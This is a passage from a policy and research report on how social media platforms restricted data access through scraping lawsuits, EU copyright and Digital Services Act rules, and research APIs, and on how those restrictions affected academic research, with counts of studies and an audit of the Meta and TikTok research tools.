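Gonzalez Rogers gave Google until 30 November 2026 to file a third version and said she would otherwise dismiss the case for good. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she has not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

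SerpApi filed counterclaims against Reddit in New York on 28 August under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. It says that Reddit's ban on crawlers, from which Google is exempt, has kept Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines from indexing new conversations since July 2024. SearchGuard did not exist for the first six months of that period, and Reddit's lawyer conceded in court that Reddit has no section 1201 claim for 2024. SerpApi argues that this gap shows Reddit shut out the other search engines for commercial reasons, not to protect copyright. Neither side has yet had to prove its case.

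### Free-riding and control

Reddit defends these powers by arguing that scrapers benefit from a service without sharing its costs. If Perplexity can get posts through SerpApi, it has no reason to pay for them as Google and OpenAI do. Engelmayer accepted that this lost licensing income was a plausible injury. He also gave weight to Reddit's delete feature, which he found helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction or fertility.

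Opponents reply that the platform is charging for other people's work. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, argues that access fees meant for AI companies also shut out everyone else. Masnick also finds it odd that Google objects to scraping, since Google built its own business on it. SerpApi, whose business depends on open access, makes much the same argument for it.

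The free-riding argument shows that scraping can cost a platform money, but copyright law deliberately allows a lot of free-riding. Anyone can reuse facts, and copyrights eventually expire. A contract that forbids copying has neither limit, and a platform can impose it on millions of people who never negotiated it. Platforms have a better case when they object to how a scraper collects posts, for example by using fake accounts or overloading servers, than when they claim control over the text.

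That distinction is hard to maintain, however, because a platform can put a login or an automated test in front of a public page, and copying the page then becomes a matter of improper access. Under American law, platforms therefore have an incentive to close pages to ordinary readers as well.

### European Union law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive deals with copying for analysis more directly. It has two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large collections of material.

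Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, archives and similar institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies so that others can check the results. Contracts cannot override these rights, so a platform's terms cannot stop a university from mining posts that it can lawfully read. But Article 3 does not oblige platforms to give universities access, and platforms may take measures to protect their systems. Researchers' right to demand data comes from a different law, the Digital Services Act.

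Article 4 covers everyone else, including AI companies, journalists and independent researchers. They may also copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting such opt-outs.

The right to opt out again belongs to the rights holder, who for most posts is the user. A platform with a non-exclusive licence may not be able to opt out on its users' behalf, but it may have a right of its own. Since 1996 the EU has given companies a separate right over databases they have invested substantially in assembling, which has no equivalent in the United States. A platform that qualifies could reserve that right against AI companies, but not against universities that rely on Article 3.

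The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a dataset of links to billions of images, for copying one of his pictures while checking that images matched their captions. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception in Germany's version of Article 3, although commercial developers also used the dataset. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

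Neither exception overrides data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people even if they published it themselves, and it can still apply to posts written under a pseudonym. Anyone who collects such posts needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that the posters' interests do not outweigh. Collecting posts that reveal someone's health or political opinions needs further justification. For researchers with suitable safeguards, the GDPR relaxes some duties, such as notifying every person whose data they hold.

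Platforms can also be fined if they let scrapers in. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million after scrapers used Facebook's contact-finding tools to gather personal data on about 533 million users, which later appeared online. Meta can therefore cite a legal duty in Europe when it blocks bulk collection of profiles. It has no argument as strong for restricting access to public posts by politicians or newspapers.

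## The effects on research and how they were measured

Closure has stopped some research, but there is no record of the studies that were never carried out. Researchers have estimated the loss by counting published studies and asking colleagues what happened to their projects. All the counts show that research using social media data grew for more than a decade and then shrank. It is harder to establish how much of the decline was due to closure.

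### Counts of published studies

The largest count covers only Twitter. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) searched eight academic databases, mainly for papers with "Twitter" close to "data", "API" or "dataset" in the title, abstract or keywords. They excluded results containing the word "survey" to drop papers that had only recruited participants on Twitter. They then read at least 50 results from each database and judged that 80% to 97% of them used Twitter data.

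The team released a first count in April 2024 and a longer one in 2025.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Studies found | 27,453 | 33,306 |
| Journals and conferences | 7,432 | 8,914 |
| Citations to those studies | 1,303,142 | 610,738 |
| Change in 2023 | −13% | +0.6% |
| Change in 2024 | Not covered | −13% |

The 2024 version of *RIP Twitter API* put the 13% fall in 2023, the year Twitter began charging. The 2025 version shows no change in 2023 and a fall of the same size in 2024. The team first counted papers on 12 December 2023, before the year was over and before databases had indexed many of that year's papers, which probably explains most of the drop that later disappeared. The 2024 fall could shrink in the same way if indexing was incomplete when the team searched again. The citation total halved because the team corrected an error in how it collected citations.

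The number of Twitter studies in 2024 was about 12% below its 2022 level. It was 44% below the level it would have reached if it had kept growing by 25% a year, the median rate until 2022. The 44% figure is hard to defend as a measure of the loss, because few fields keep growing that fast and the pandemic had just increased the number of Twitter studies.

The search may also have missed papers that call the platform X, but that problem looks small. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, reviewed the titles and abstracts of 2,139 papers from ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research, and found only seven from 2023 to 2026 that mentioned X but not Twitter.

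Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, looked beyond Twitter. They took 59 highly ranked journals in communication, economics, political science, psychology, sociology and interdisciplinary science, which had published nearly 860,000 papers, and worked as follows:

1. They searched the full text on the journals' websites for eight platform names, which matched 27,951 papers.
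2. They drew a sample of 5,218 papers, spread across journals and years.
3. Six people labelled some of the papers, recording whether each one was an empirical study and which platforms supplied its data.
4. They tested three language models against those labels and had one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, label the whole sample. It agreed with the human coders every time on whether a paper was empirical, and at least 91% of the time on the platforms.
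5. They scaled the results up to all the matched papers.

An estimated 0.78% of the journals' papers, or roughly 6,700, analysed social media data. Of these, 51% used data from Twitter, 36% from Facebook, 17% from YouTube and 6% from Reddit. Research of this kind grew by about 235% between 2010 and the early 2020s, levelled off, and declined between 2022 and 2024. Twitter and Facebook studies drove the decline. The model's mistakes in identifying platforms could distort the shares a little, but they would not produce a downward trend unless they became more common over time.

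Yang and colleagues also found that Web of Science, one of the databases behind the Twitter count, misses many relevant papers. The true number of Twitter studies is therefore probably well above 33,306, though a constant undercount would not affect the trend.

### A survey of researchers

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had campaigned against Twitter's new prices, surveyed 167 people from universities and civil society groups for Reuters in September 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Study*. They had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 projects. Notes on snurb.info from a conference talk give the share as about 60% of all projects and the number of responding research groups as 168.

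These answers are better evidence about cause than the counts are, because the respondents knew why they had stopped. But the 60% describes only those who replied and may be far too high for Twitter researchers in general, since someone whose project had just collapsed had more reason to fill in the form than someone who had finished with Twitter years earlier. The total also combines projects that moved to another platform and finished there with projects that researchers abandoned.

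The survey is most useful for the specific losses it identified. Many respondents could no longer maintain software, dashboards or public datasets they had built. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who worked on the survey, gives the example of Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts. Elon Musk had cited it when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

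Twitter or X still appeared in the title or abstract of 29 of the 186 ICWSM papers in 2026, though some of those may use tweets collected before 2023. Lukito's statement to CJR that "all research pertaining to Twitter has effectively ended" therefore goes too far.

Besides money, respondents worried about possible legal action over their data or findings, which 104 of the 167 mentioned. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate two months before the survey.

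### Other reasons for the decline

Papers often appear a year or more after their authors collect the data. Murtfeldt and colleagues assume that much of the research published in 2023 used tweets gathered before the shutdown. By the same reasoning, the end of free access in 2023 cannot explain a decline that Yang and colleagues date from 2022. The closure of CrowdTangle in August 2024 also cannot explain much of the fall in Facebook papers, since few of the studies it prevented would have come out by the end of that year.

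*The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (2025) compared 1,409 urban studies that used social media data with 122,398 urban papers of all kinds. The publication rate for the social media studies began to fall even earlier, in 2021, and the rate for those using Twitter dropped more sharply from 2022. Smith, Gould and Manley, who wrote the paper, say the reasons are unclear. One possible contributor is that Twitter removed most precise location tags in 2019, since much of this research depends on knowing where people were when they posted.

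The pandemic also makes the effect of Twitter's API changes harder to measure. Yang and colleagues found a surge in Twitter studies from 2020 to 2022, and COVID-19 was the most common topic in their sample. It accounted for more than 60% of the economics papers that used social media data. Interest in it was bound to fade, so the number of studies would have fallen somewhat even if Twitter had not changed its API. A count that excluded COVID-19 papers would help, because the pandemic could not explain a steep fall in the remaining studies.

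Ordinary users were leaving too. Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large national surveys and found that visiting and posting on Twitter and Facebook had each fallen by nearly 50% in four years. Democrats accounted for most of the decline on Twitter. Scholars may reasonably have lost interest in studying a platform whose audience was shrinking and changing, and many were leaving it themselves. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover triggered academic exodus, study suggests* describes a study showing that academics posted less after Musk bought the company, though the study could not establish why. It relied on the free API, so repeating it would now be expensive.

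Closure is still the most likely main cause of the fall in Twitter studies in 2024. The price of a large project had risen from nothing to tens of thousands of dollars, and researchers said they were abandoning work because of it. But the 13% figure measures the combined effect of everything that changed, and it doesn't cover the years after 2024. If the delay between collecting data and publishing is as long as it seems, most of the papers that would have used tweets from 2023 and 2024 would have come out later.

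### Checking earlier studies

Closure also affects published research. Because Twitter's rules let academics share little more than tweet ID numbers, researchers who wanted to check a study had to collect the tweets again. They could not retrieve deleted tweets, and since 2023 they have had to pay for the rest.

*Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) examined 50 papers in seven major political science journals that analysed the content of tweets. Of these, 60% shared neither the tweets' text nor their ID numbers, and another 20% shared only the ID numbers. The rest posted the text, which technically broke Twitter's rules but made their results much easier to check.

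In May 2023, just before the academic API closed, Küpfer tried to re-collect the tweets in 16 datasets. On average, 78% of tweets were still available in datasets on ordinary subjects, but only 36% in datasets on sensitive ones such as hate speech, terrorism and disinformation. The 36% is a rough figure because it comes from only six datasets, but the gap is wide and easily explained, since platforms remove hateful and violent posts and users often delete their own.

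One affected study, by Kim, examined violent tweets about American politicians around the 2020 election. Kim had published the ID numbers of 215,923 tweets. When Küpfer requested those tweets in November 2022, only 35,552 (16%) came back. Twitter's account suspensions caused just over half of the removals, and users' own actions caused the rest.

After accounting for politicians' party, office and number of followers, Kim had found that violent tweets mentioned women more often than men. That difference almost disappeared in the surviving tweets. Their timeline no longer reflected the Capitol riot of January 2021, and they contained almost no mentions of Mike Pence, a main target in the original data. When Küpfer resampled the surviving tweets to restore the original balance of party and gender, the estimate for women was no longer significantly different from Kim's. The missing tweets had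 therefore caused the discrepancy. Anyone who repeated the study without knowing this could have wrongly concluded that Kim had made a mistake.

Deletion had already damaged replication while the API was free, and Twitter's price increase made replication harder still. In 2023, collecting Kim's 215,923 tweets again would have cost $5,000, or $2,200 if the work was spread over 22 months. At X's late-2026 price it would cost at most $1,080, which a funded team could manage. But Kim had picked out the violent tweets from more than 300 million. Collecting that many would cost $1.5 million and take more than eight years at X's monthly cap.

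Küpfer suggests sharing tweets in a scrambled form that nobody can turn back into text. Other researchers could then rerun calculations such as word counts, but could not read a tweet to judge whether the original researcher was right to label it violent.

This is a problem on YouTube as well as Twitter. *Social Media Research Methods and Digital Traces*, an overview of recent work, cites evidence that YouTube's search API stops returning most videos within months.

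### Fields and countries

Communication research has the most to lose, judging by how much it used platform data. In the journals that Yang and colleagues studied, 12.9% of communication papers used such data, compared with 5.1% in political science, 1.2% in psychology and under 0.7% in economics.

Science and engineering journals and conferences published 27% of Twitter studies, and social science ones only 7%. But social science accounted for 24% of the hundred most-cited papers, the largest share of any field. Engineers who need short texts to test a program can often find them elsewhere, while a political scientist studying how senators used Twitter needs data from Twitter itself. The loss in social science may therefore be greater than its share of the papers suggests.

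Research on emergencies is also vulnerable to the loss of data access because it needs posts as they appear. Traffic, disasters and the pandemic were the subjects of 17.6% of the urban studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed. *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research* found that infectious disease was the most common subject of public health research using tweets, even before COVID-19.

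The evidence on differences between countries covers access to data, not the number of papers lost. *Price, proficiency, or permission* (Lukito and Mimizuka, 2026) compared 72 ways of obtaining platform data for election research. The three barriers in its title put scholars outside the West, and those with little funding, at a disadvantage. A subscription priced in dollars uses up a larger share of a grant in Brazil than in Germany, and TikTok does not offer its research API to Brazilians.

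Brazil consistently had the lowest level of data access among the places that NetLab UFRJ's *Foreword* compares. Santini, who leads that laboratory, finds that the European Union and the United Kingdom get better terms, particularly for advertising data. *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset* is incomplete because Twitter cut off a Brazilian team's access on 24 July 2023, while the team was still collecting reposts from the country's 2022 presidential election.

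This inequality existed before platforms closed their data. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* describes a "comparative data drought" outside the United States and Europe even in the years of free APIs. Research on this inequality also includes few of the people it affects. Of the 19 researchers Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed, 12 worked in the EU, six in the United States and one in Latin America.

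### Whether research relied too much on Twitter

About 21% of Americans use Twitter, yet it supplied data for half of the social media studies in Yang and colleagues' sample. YouTube, which about 84% of Americans use, supplied data for 17%. In the paper on the Library of Congress archive, Gayo-Avello explained that researchers used Twitter because it had a convenient API, although it had neither the most users nor the best data. Murtfeldt and colleagues concede that researchers may have relied on Twitter too heavily.

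Some academics see a benefit in closure. One told Research Professional News that the changes at Twitter were awful, but that he was partly happy to see people move on because they might develop better tools for studying other platforms.

Whether relying on Twitter was a mistake depends on the research question. Tweets are a bad guide to what the typical American thinks about vaccines, but they were a good source for studying how politicians and journalists argued in public. More of them were on Twitter than on any other platform, and Lukito gives their large presence there as a main reason for studying it.

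The ICWSM papers are a rough test of whether research has broadened. The share mentioning Twitter fell from 45.7% in 2012–2016 to 24.8% in 2022–2026. The number mentioning it fell less, from about 230 to 189, because the conference grew. Papers mentioning Reddit rose from about 6 to 117 between the same periods, and in 2026 they outnumbered those mentioning Twitter by 30 to 29. Bluesky and Mastodon, another newer network open to researchers, had at most 11 papers between them from 2023 to 2026.

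A paper may mention a platform without using its data, and Twitter's share peaked well before 2023. Some of the recent fall also reflects a change of subject, since a third of the 2026 papers mention language models or generative AI. With those cautions, closure seems to have broadened research only a little. Many researchers moved to Reddit, another site with plenty of text and, at the time, a free API. Yang and colleagues report more work on TikTok and YouTube, but also find that 83% of social media studies use a single platform.

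### Scraping, donated data and other platforms

Scraping lets researchers continue a project without the platform's permission, but the results are harder to trust. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that scrapes X, TikTok and Instagram. The paper warns that X's search may leave out posts and that the project's scrapers break more easily than an API. The project had no scraper ready for Facebook when CrowdTangle closed, so it has no Facebook data from August 2024 to January 2025.

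Some researchers keep their samples very small to avoid trouble. *Using Social Media to Maximize the Research Impact of Surgeons* used no more than 20 posts per account. Others may scrape but not publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a researcher who also uses a platform's API could lose that access by admitting to scraping.

A scraper can also receive a different page from the one a reader saw. The overview of recent methods cites a study of news consumption in which the largest errors came from paywalls, logins and cookie notices that were shown to the scraper but not to the reader. Recording pages in the reader's own browser avoids this, but requires the reader's cooperation.

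Data donation relies on users' cooperation. In many countries the law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. A volunteer requests the file from the platform, downloads it and passes it to the researchers. The platform cannot easily refuse, and the volunteer has agreed to take part, unlike the people in a scraped dataset. The files can also include what someone watched or clicked on, whereas APIs have mostly supplied what people posted.

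Küpfer notes that data donation limits researchers to people they can reach and who consent, and that researchers often cannot ask for data on sensitive subjects. People who send threats to politicians, for example, are unlikely to donate their messages. Recruiting is also slow, so donated datasets usually cover far fewer people than API datasets did.

Libraries can fill part of the gap. While the academic API was still running, the German National Library asked researchers to help it archive all tweets in German, and it plans to let people use the collection on its own systems. The archive will help historians of the Twitter years, but not researchers studying X today.

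Most of the researchers in the Coalition's survey who planned to change platform chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. Researchers who moved to Reddit in 2023 will lose its free public API in March 2027. TikTok must approve the project, and video from TikTok or YouTube is harder to analyse in bulk than text. Meta's research tool leaves out small accounts, although *Platforms' Research API Data Access* found that such accounts supplied a substantial share of the posts Instagram recommended to a test account.

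## Researcher access as a legal right in the EU

In the European Union, some researchers can claim access to platform data as a legal right instead of relying on scraping, donated data or paid APIs. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on the duties of online services, requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers under specified conditions. The right is narrower than free access to Twitter's API was, because it covers only research into certain dangers to society. By mid-September 2026, no regulator had approved a request for non-public data.

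The duty applies to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms or search engines because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ireland supervises most of them because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

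The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list these as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A study of threats against election candidates would qualify, but a study of how r/AskReddit users argue about film endings probably would not.

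### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a route to public data in paragraph 12 and a route to non-public data in paragraph 4. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article in full.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Whatever anyone can see in the platform's interface, in real time where technically possible | Data that the platform holds but does not show |
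| Where they apply | The platform | A national regulator |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a university post | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |
| In use since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

The non-public route covers data that the free APIs never provided. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the procedure, gives examples including records of what individual users saw and clicked on, the data behind recommendations, archives of moderated posts, and the results of experiments that platforms run before launching a feature. Facebook's internal research on teenagers, which the public learned about only from a leak, is the kind of material a researcher might now request.

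The public route is closer to a replacement for the access that researchers lost. Most platforms responded by building research APIs, and they decide for themselves who qualifies. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* summarises complaints, collected by the Commission in 2024, that platforms rejected applications without explanation, took weeks or months to answer, and turned down projects that did not deal exclusively with systemic risks in the EU. Some platforms reportedly also wanted to see draft publications before release. Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* describes the platforms' handling of requests as inconsistent and often arbitrary, and says it hampered civil society groups during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

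Researchers and platforms also disagree about whether paragraph 12 protects scraping. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford University, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) that the paragraph lets researchers collect or scrape what platforms display to users. Meta's and TikTok's terms forbid this and direct researchers to the official tools.

### A request for non-public data, step by step

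To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must satisfy seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) sets out:

- affiliation with a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of who is funding the research
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential
- a request for no more data, and for no longer, than the research needs
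- a purpose connected with systemic risks or with what platforms do to reduce them
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

The application then proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers check whether public data would answer their question. If they want something that other sources also supply, they must explain why those sources are inadequate, for example because a platform's API is unreliable.
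2. They look through the catalogue of data that each platform has to publish. They may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.
3. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Each application covers one platform and names every member of the team.
4. If they applied at home, their own regulator gives an initial opinion and forwards the application. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
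5. Within 80 working days of the application, that regulator either refuses it and explains why, or sends the platform a "reasoned request". This specifies the data, the date by which the platform must provide them, and the conditions of access. The regulator can take longer if it gives its reasons.
6. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to rule on it.
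7. The platform sends the data, or admits the researchers to a secure computing environment where they can analyse the data but not take them away.

Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and a request can take nearly five months if the platform seeks changes, even when everyone meets the deadlines. This is too slow for researchers to follow a riot or an epidemic as it happens. The platform can also ask for mediation, though the outcome does not bind the regulator. If it believes the researchers are entitled to nothing, it may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as the request arrives, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

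Approval under Article 40(4) covers one project, so vetted researchers must apply again to use the same data in a second study. New team members must also apply. Researchers may not show the data to the reviewers of their paper. Küpfer found that most political science papers based on tweets already shared too little for others to check them. Research under Article 40(4) will be even harder to verify, because anyone checking it would need separate approval to see the data.

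### A rejected application

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an application that failed. Their team, a legal scholar and two computer scientists from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024.

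The team asked for public posts that TikTok's Research API did not supply reliably, such as all posts with a given hashtag. It also asked for non-public material, including posts that users had reported, records of videos shared outside TikTok, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The researchers applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, told them that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They worked full-time at universities, but the regulator said they had not proved their affiliation because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also said they had given too little detail about their independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, why they wanted data for the period they chose, and what they would publish. The two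 conditions they did not fail were funding and purpose, so the regulator apparently accepted paid political content on TikTok as a legitimate subject.

Goanta and Iamnitchi wrote their security plans to the standard that research funders expect, which they now think was the wrong model. A funder's decision rarely ends up in court, but a platform's lawyers can challenge a regulator's request, so the regulator needs evidence that would survive a lawsuit. The Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and information security staff from the start. Teams from more than one university may also need a contract that settles who is liable for a leak.

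Some of these problems came from inexperience. The team applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, partly to test the process, and regrets adding an unready application to the regulator's queue. A translation would have fixed the problem with affiliation. The legal and technical work is a more lasting obstacle and favours large universities that employ the necessary specialists. Article 40 will therefore do little for the poorly funded scholars whom Lukito and Mimizuka found at a disadvantage. Goanta and Iamnitchi still support strict vetting because the data are sensitive, but do not expect Article 40 to end the shortage of data in academic research.

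### Applications and approvals in 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said that week that no applicant had yet obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The official thought regulators were getting closer after a difficult start.

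Four months later, regulators had still not approved any requests for non-public data, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller said that regulators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and that the platforms' data catalogues were still superficial. No approval appears to have become public since then.

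Under the official timetable, the 80 working days allowed for the last of the 49 applications ended in early September. Regulators must have refused the applications, sent them back or extended the deadline, unless the applicants withdrew. The procedure is new and leaves most decisions to one national authority, so a slow start is understandable. But a researcher who began a three-year doctorate when the portal opened had already spent almost a year of it, and nobody in the EU had yet obtained data this way.

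### Enforcement of the right to public data

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission has enforced access to public data more actively than access to non-public data, which is unsurprising because the public-data duty is older.

X was the first company the European Commission fined under the Digital Services Act. In preliminary findings in July 2024, the Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that its process for granting API access discouraged them or left them with disproportionately high fees. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. Researcher access was one of three grounds for the fine, according to Verfassungsblog. The others were X's paid blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its advertising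 archive.

In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, criticising burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Before a final decision, a company can respond to such findings or offer binding commitments, as the shopping site AliExpress did in June 2025. The Commission's May 2026 list of results on data access included the AliExpress commitments and the fine on X, but no decision on Meta or TikTok. The Commission fined X 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, decisions on Meta and TikTok would come around March 2027.

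In August 2026, the Commission designated Reddit and the games platform Roblox as very large platforms, and ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services. Companies have four months from designation to comply, so Reddit's duties to researchers begin in December 2026, three months before it closes its public API.

Article 40 does not oblige Reddit to keep that API. Reddit must give eligible researchers access to public posts by some means, and it could build a closed system like Meta's. The designation should still help researchers who study, for example, drug advice given to teenagers in the EU, because they would otherwise have to negotiate a commercial agreement. People who use Reddit data to study language or test software will gain nothing from it.

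### What Meta's and TikTok's research tools leave out

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Meta's Content Library or TikTok's Research API omits, because they do not know everything that users see. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen recorded the posts that two test accounts received and then looked for the same posts in the official tools.

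One account used Instagram from 16 July to 6 November 2024, during the US presidential election campaign. The other used TikTok from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around the German federal election. Software scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed, which recommend posts from accounts the user may not follow. A language model scored each post's relevance to the election, and the software "liked" the relevant ones, which prompted the platforms to recommend more like them. The accounts received over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours of scrolling. The software saved each post as it appeared, so it stayed in the record even if it was later deleted.

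Bekavac and Mayer searched the official tools between March and June 2025. TikTok's tool accepts a video's ID number, which made matching simple. Meta's tool uses its own identifiers, so the researchers had to match Instagram posts by account, date and caption, and manually check the 79 posts that had no caption.

One study concluded that researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts it examined. For the posts they could retrieve, the platforms' tools supplied 17% of the metadata fields on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. Metadata fields are the pieces of information sent with a post, such as its time, author and any warning labels.

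The Instagram figure closely matches a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study period, the Library gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. Bekavac and Mayer applied each threshold to the posts that their Instagram account had received. For every 1,000 posts, the results are:

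| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts hidden | Posts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 494 | 506 |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 115 | 885 |
| 100 | November 2025 | 25 | 975 |

Of the 494 posts that the old rule hid, 469 come from accounts that are now large enough, so Meta has removed about 95% of the loss that the original threshold caused. Because the team searched the Library after the threshold had fallen to 1,000, the 50% figure is best read as a measure of the old rule, not of the Library's coverage today. The 975 figure is not a full measure of current coverage either, because the Library also leaves out age-restricted posts and any that have been deleted or made private.

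TikTok has no follower threshold. It excludes posts by users under 18, but these made up only 0.64% of what the test account received. Most of the missing quarter may have gone offline for everyone. When Bekavac and Mayer checked TikTok itself on 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the posts were no longer online, close to the share they could not retrieve through the API. That loss would still matter to researchers, since between a third and two-fifths of the vanished posts had passed 100,000 plays, and the most popular had reached about three million.

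Political posts disappeared faster, with only 53.6% still online on 4 March, compared with 79.2% of other posts. But the language model was instructed to score TikTok videos by how far they supported the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. The result is therefore mainly about videos promoting one party, and at most about 400 of them, since political posts made up 9.7% of the TikTok feed. The result also does not show who removed them. TikTok may have taken them down for breaking its rules, or users may have deleted campaign material after the vote on 23 February.

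The metadata figures rest on less evidence. TikTok's 17% comes from another team's comparison in July 2023, when the Research API offered 32 fields and the website returned 186. TikTok has revised the API since then. Instagram's 42% comes from a single post, for which Meta's API supplied 100 of 236 fields. Both figures also count trivial and important fields equally. The gap is still a problem for some studies, because the names of the missing Instagram fields suggest that they record moderation decisions, limits on sharing and the detection of AI-generated images. Researchers need that information to judge whether a platform is reducing a risk, and they could ask for it under Article 40(4) once regulators begin approving requests.

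Both tools miss some material by design. Posts can take up to 48 hours to appear in TikTok's API, and posts from new accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's, so a video that goes viral and disappears within a day may never be included. Neither tool includes live streams or Instagram Stories, which normally last 24 hours. The test accounts did not collect these formats, so the audit could not measure their share of people's viewing.

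Meta also limits each researcher to 1,000 searches and 500,000 comments a week. The most commented post in the sample had about 3.2 million comments, which would take one researcher more than six weeks to collect. Researchers must refresh TikTok data at least every 30 days, and Meta sends them lists of posts to delete. The Commission's regulation generally forbids such requirements and restrictions on analytical software unless the regulator has included them in the conditions of access, but this protection applies only to non-public data.

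The audit used one test account per platform, so a different pair of accounts could have produced quite different numbers. Both accounts posed as adult men in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and the Instagram account followed American politics. A teenager interested in football would have received posts from other accounts, with a different share of small ones. The two test accounts also covered different elections at different times, so their results cannot be used to rank the platforms. A single account is still enough to show that the tools left out posts that ordinary users could see.

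To run the audit, Bekavac and Mayer had to collect posts outside the official tools and compare them with official data, although both companies' terms restrict such collection. They argue that nobody could check a platform's tool using only that tool, and they want the law to let researchers scrape public data, perhaps from registered accounts that platforms could recognise. Under their proposal, platforms could still block anonymous scrapers, and the official tools would matter less because researchers could collect what those tools missed.

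### Privacy and security

Platforms objected to giving researchers access to non-public data while the Commission was drafting the rules. According to Weller, they argued that the data were highly sensitive, that researchers could not be trusted to handle them, and that researchers should be liable for any mishandling. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. This is a good answer to a company such as X, but it is weaker for records of what each person watched, which are far more revealing than public posts and which platforms do not usually sell.

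The Kogan case also gives the objection some force, but the vetting procedure answers it better than Twitter's academic API did. A regulator examines the security plan, can consult data protection authorities, and can require researchers to work in an environment from which they cannot copy anything. It can also end a researcher's access if the conditions are no longer met. The heavy paperwork that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe results largely from these protections.

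The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when the law obliges it to, and the Commission's regulation states that a reasoned request creates such an obligation. This addresses a possible objection from platforms that the GDPR forbids them to hand over personal data. The researchers need a legal basis of their own, such as a task in the public interest, and should show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data. Commercial sensitivity is not an automatic reason to refuse, although it can justify stricter conditions.

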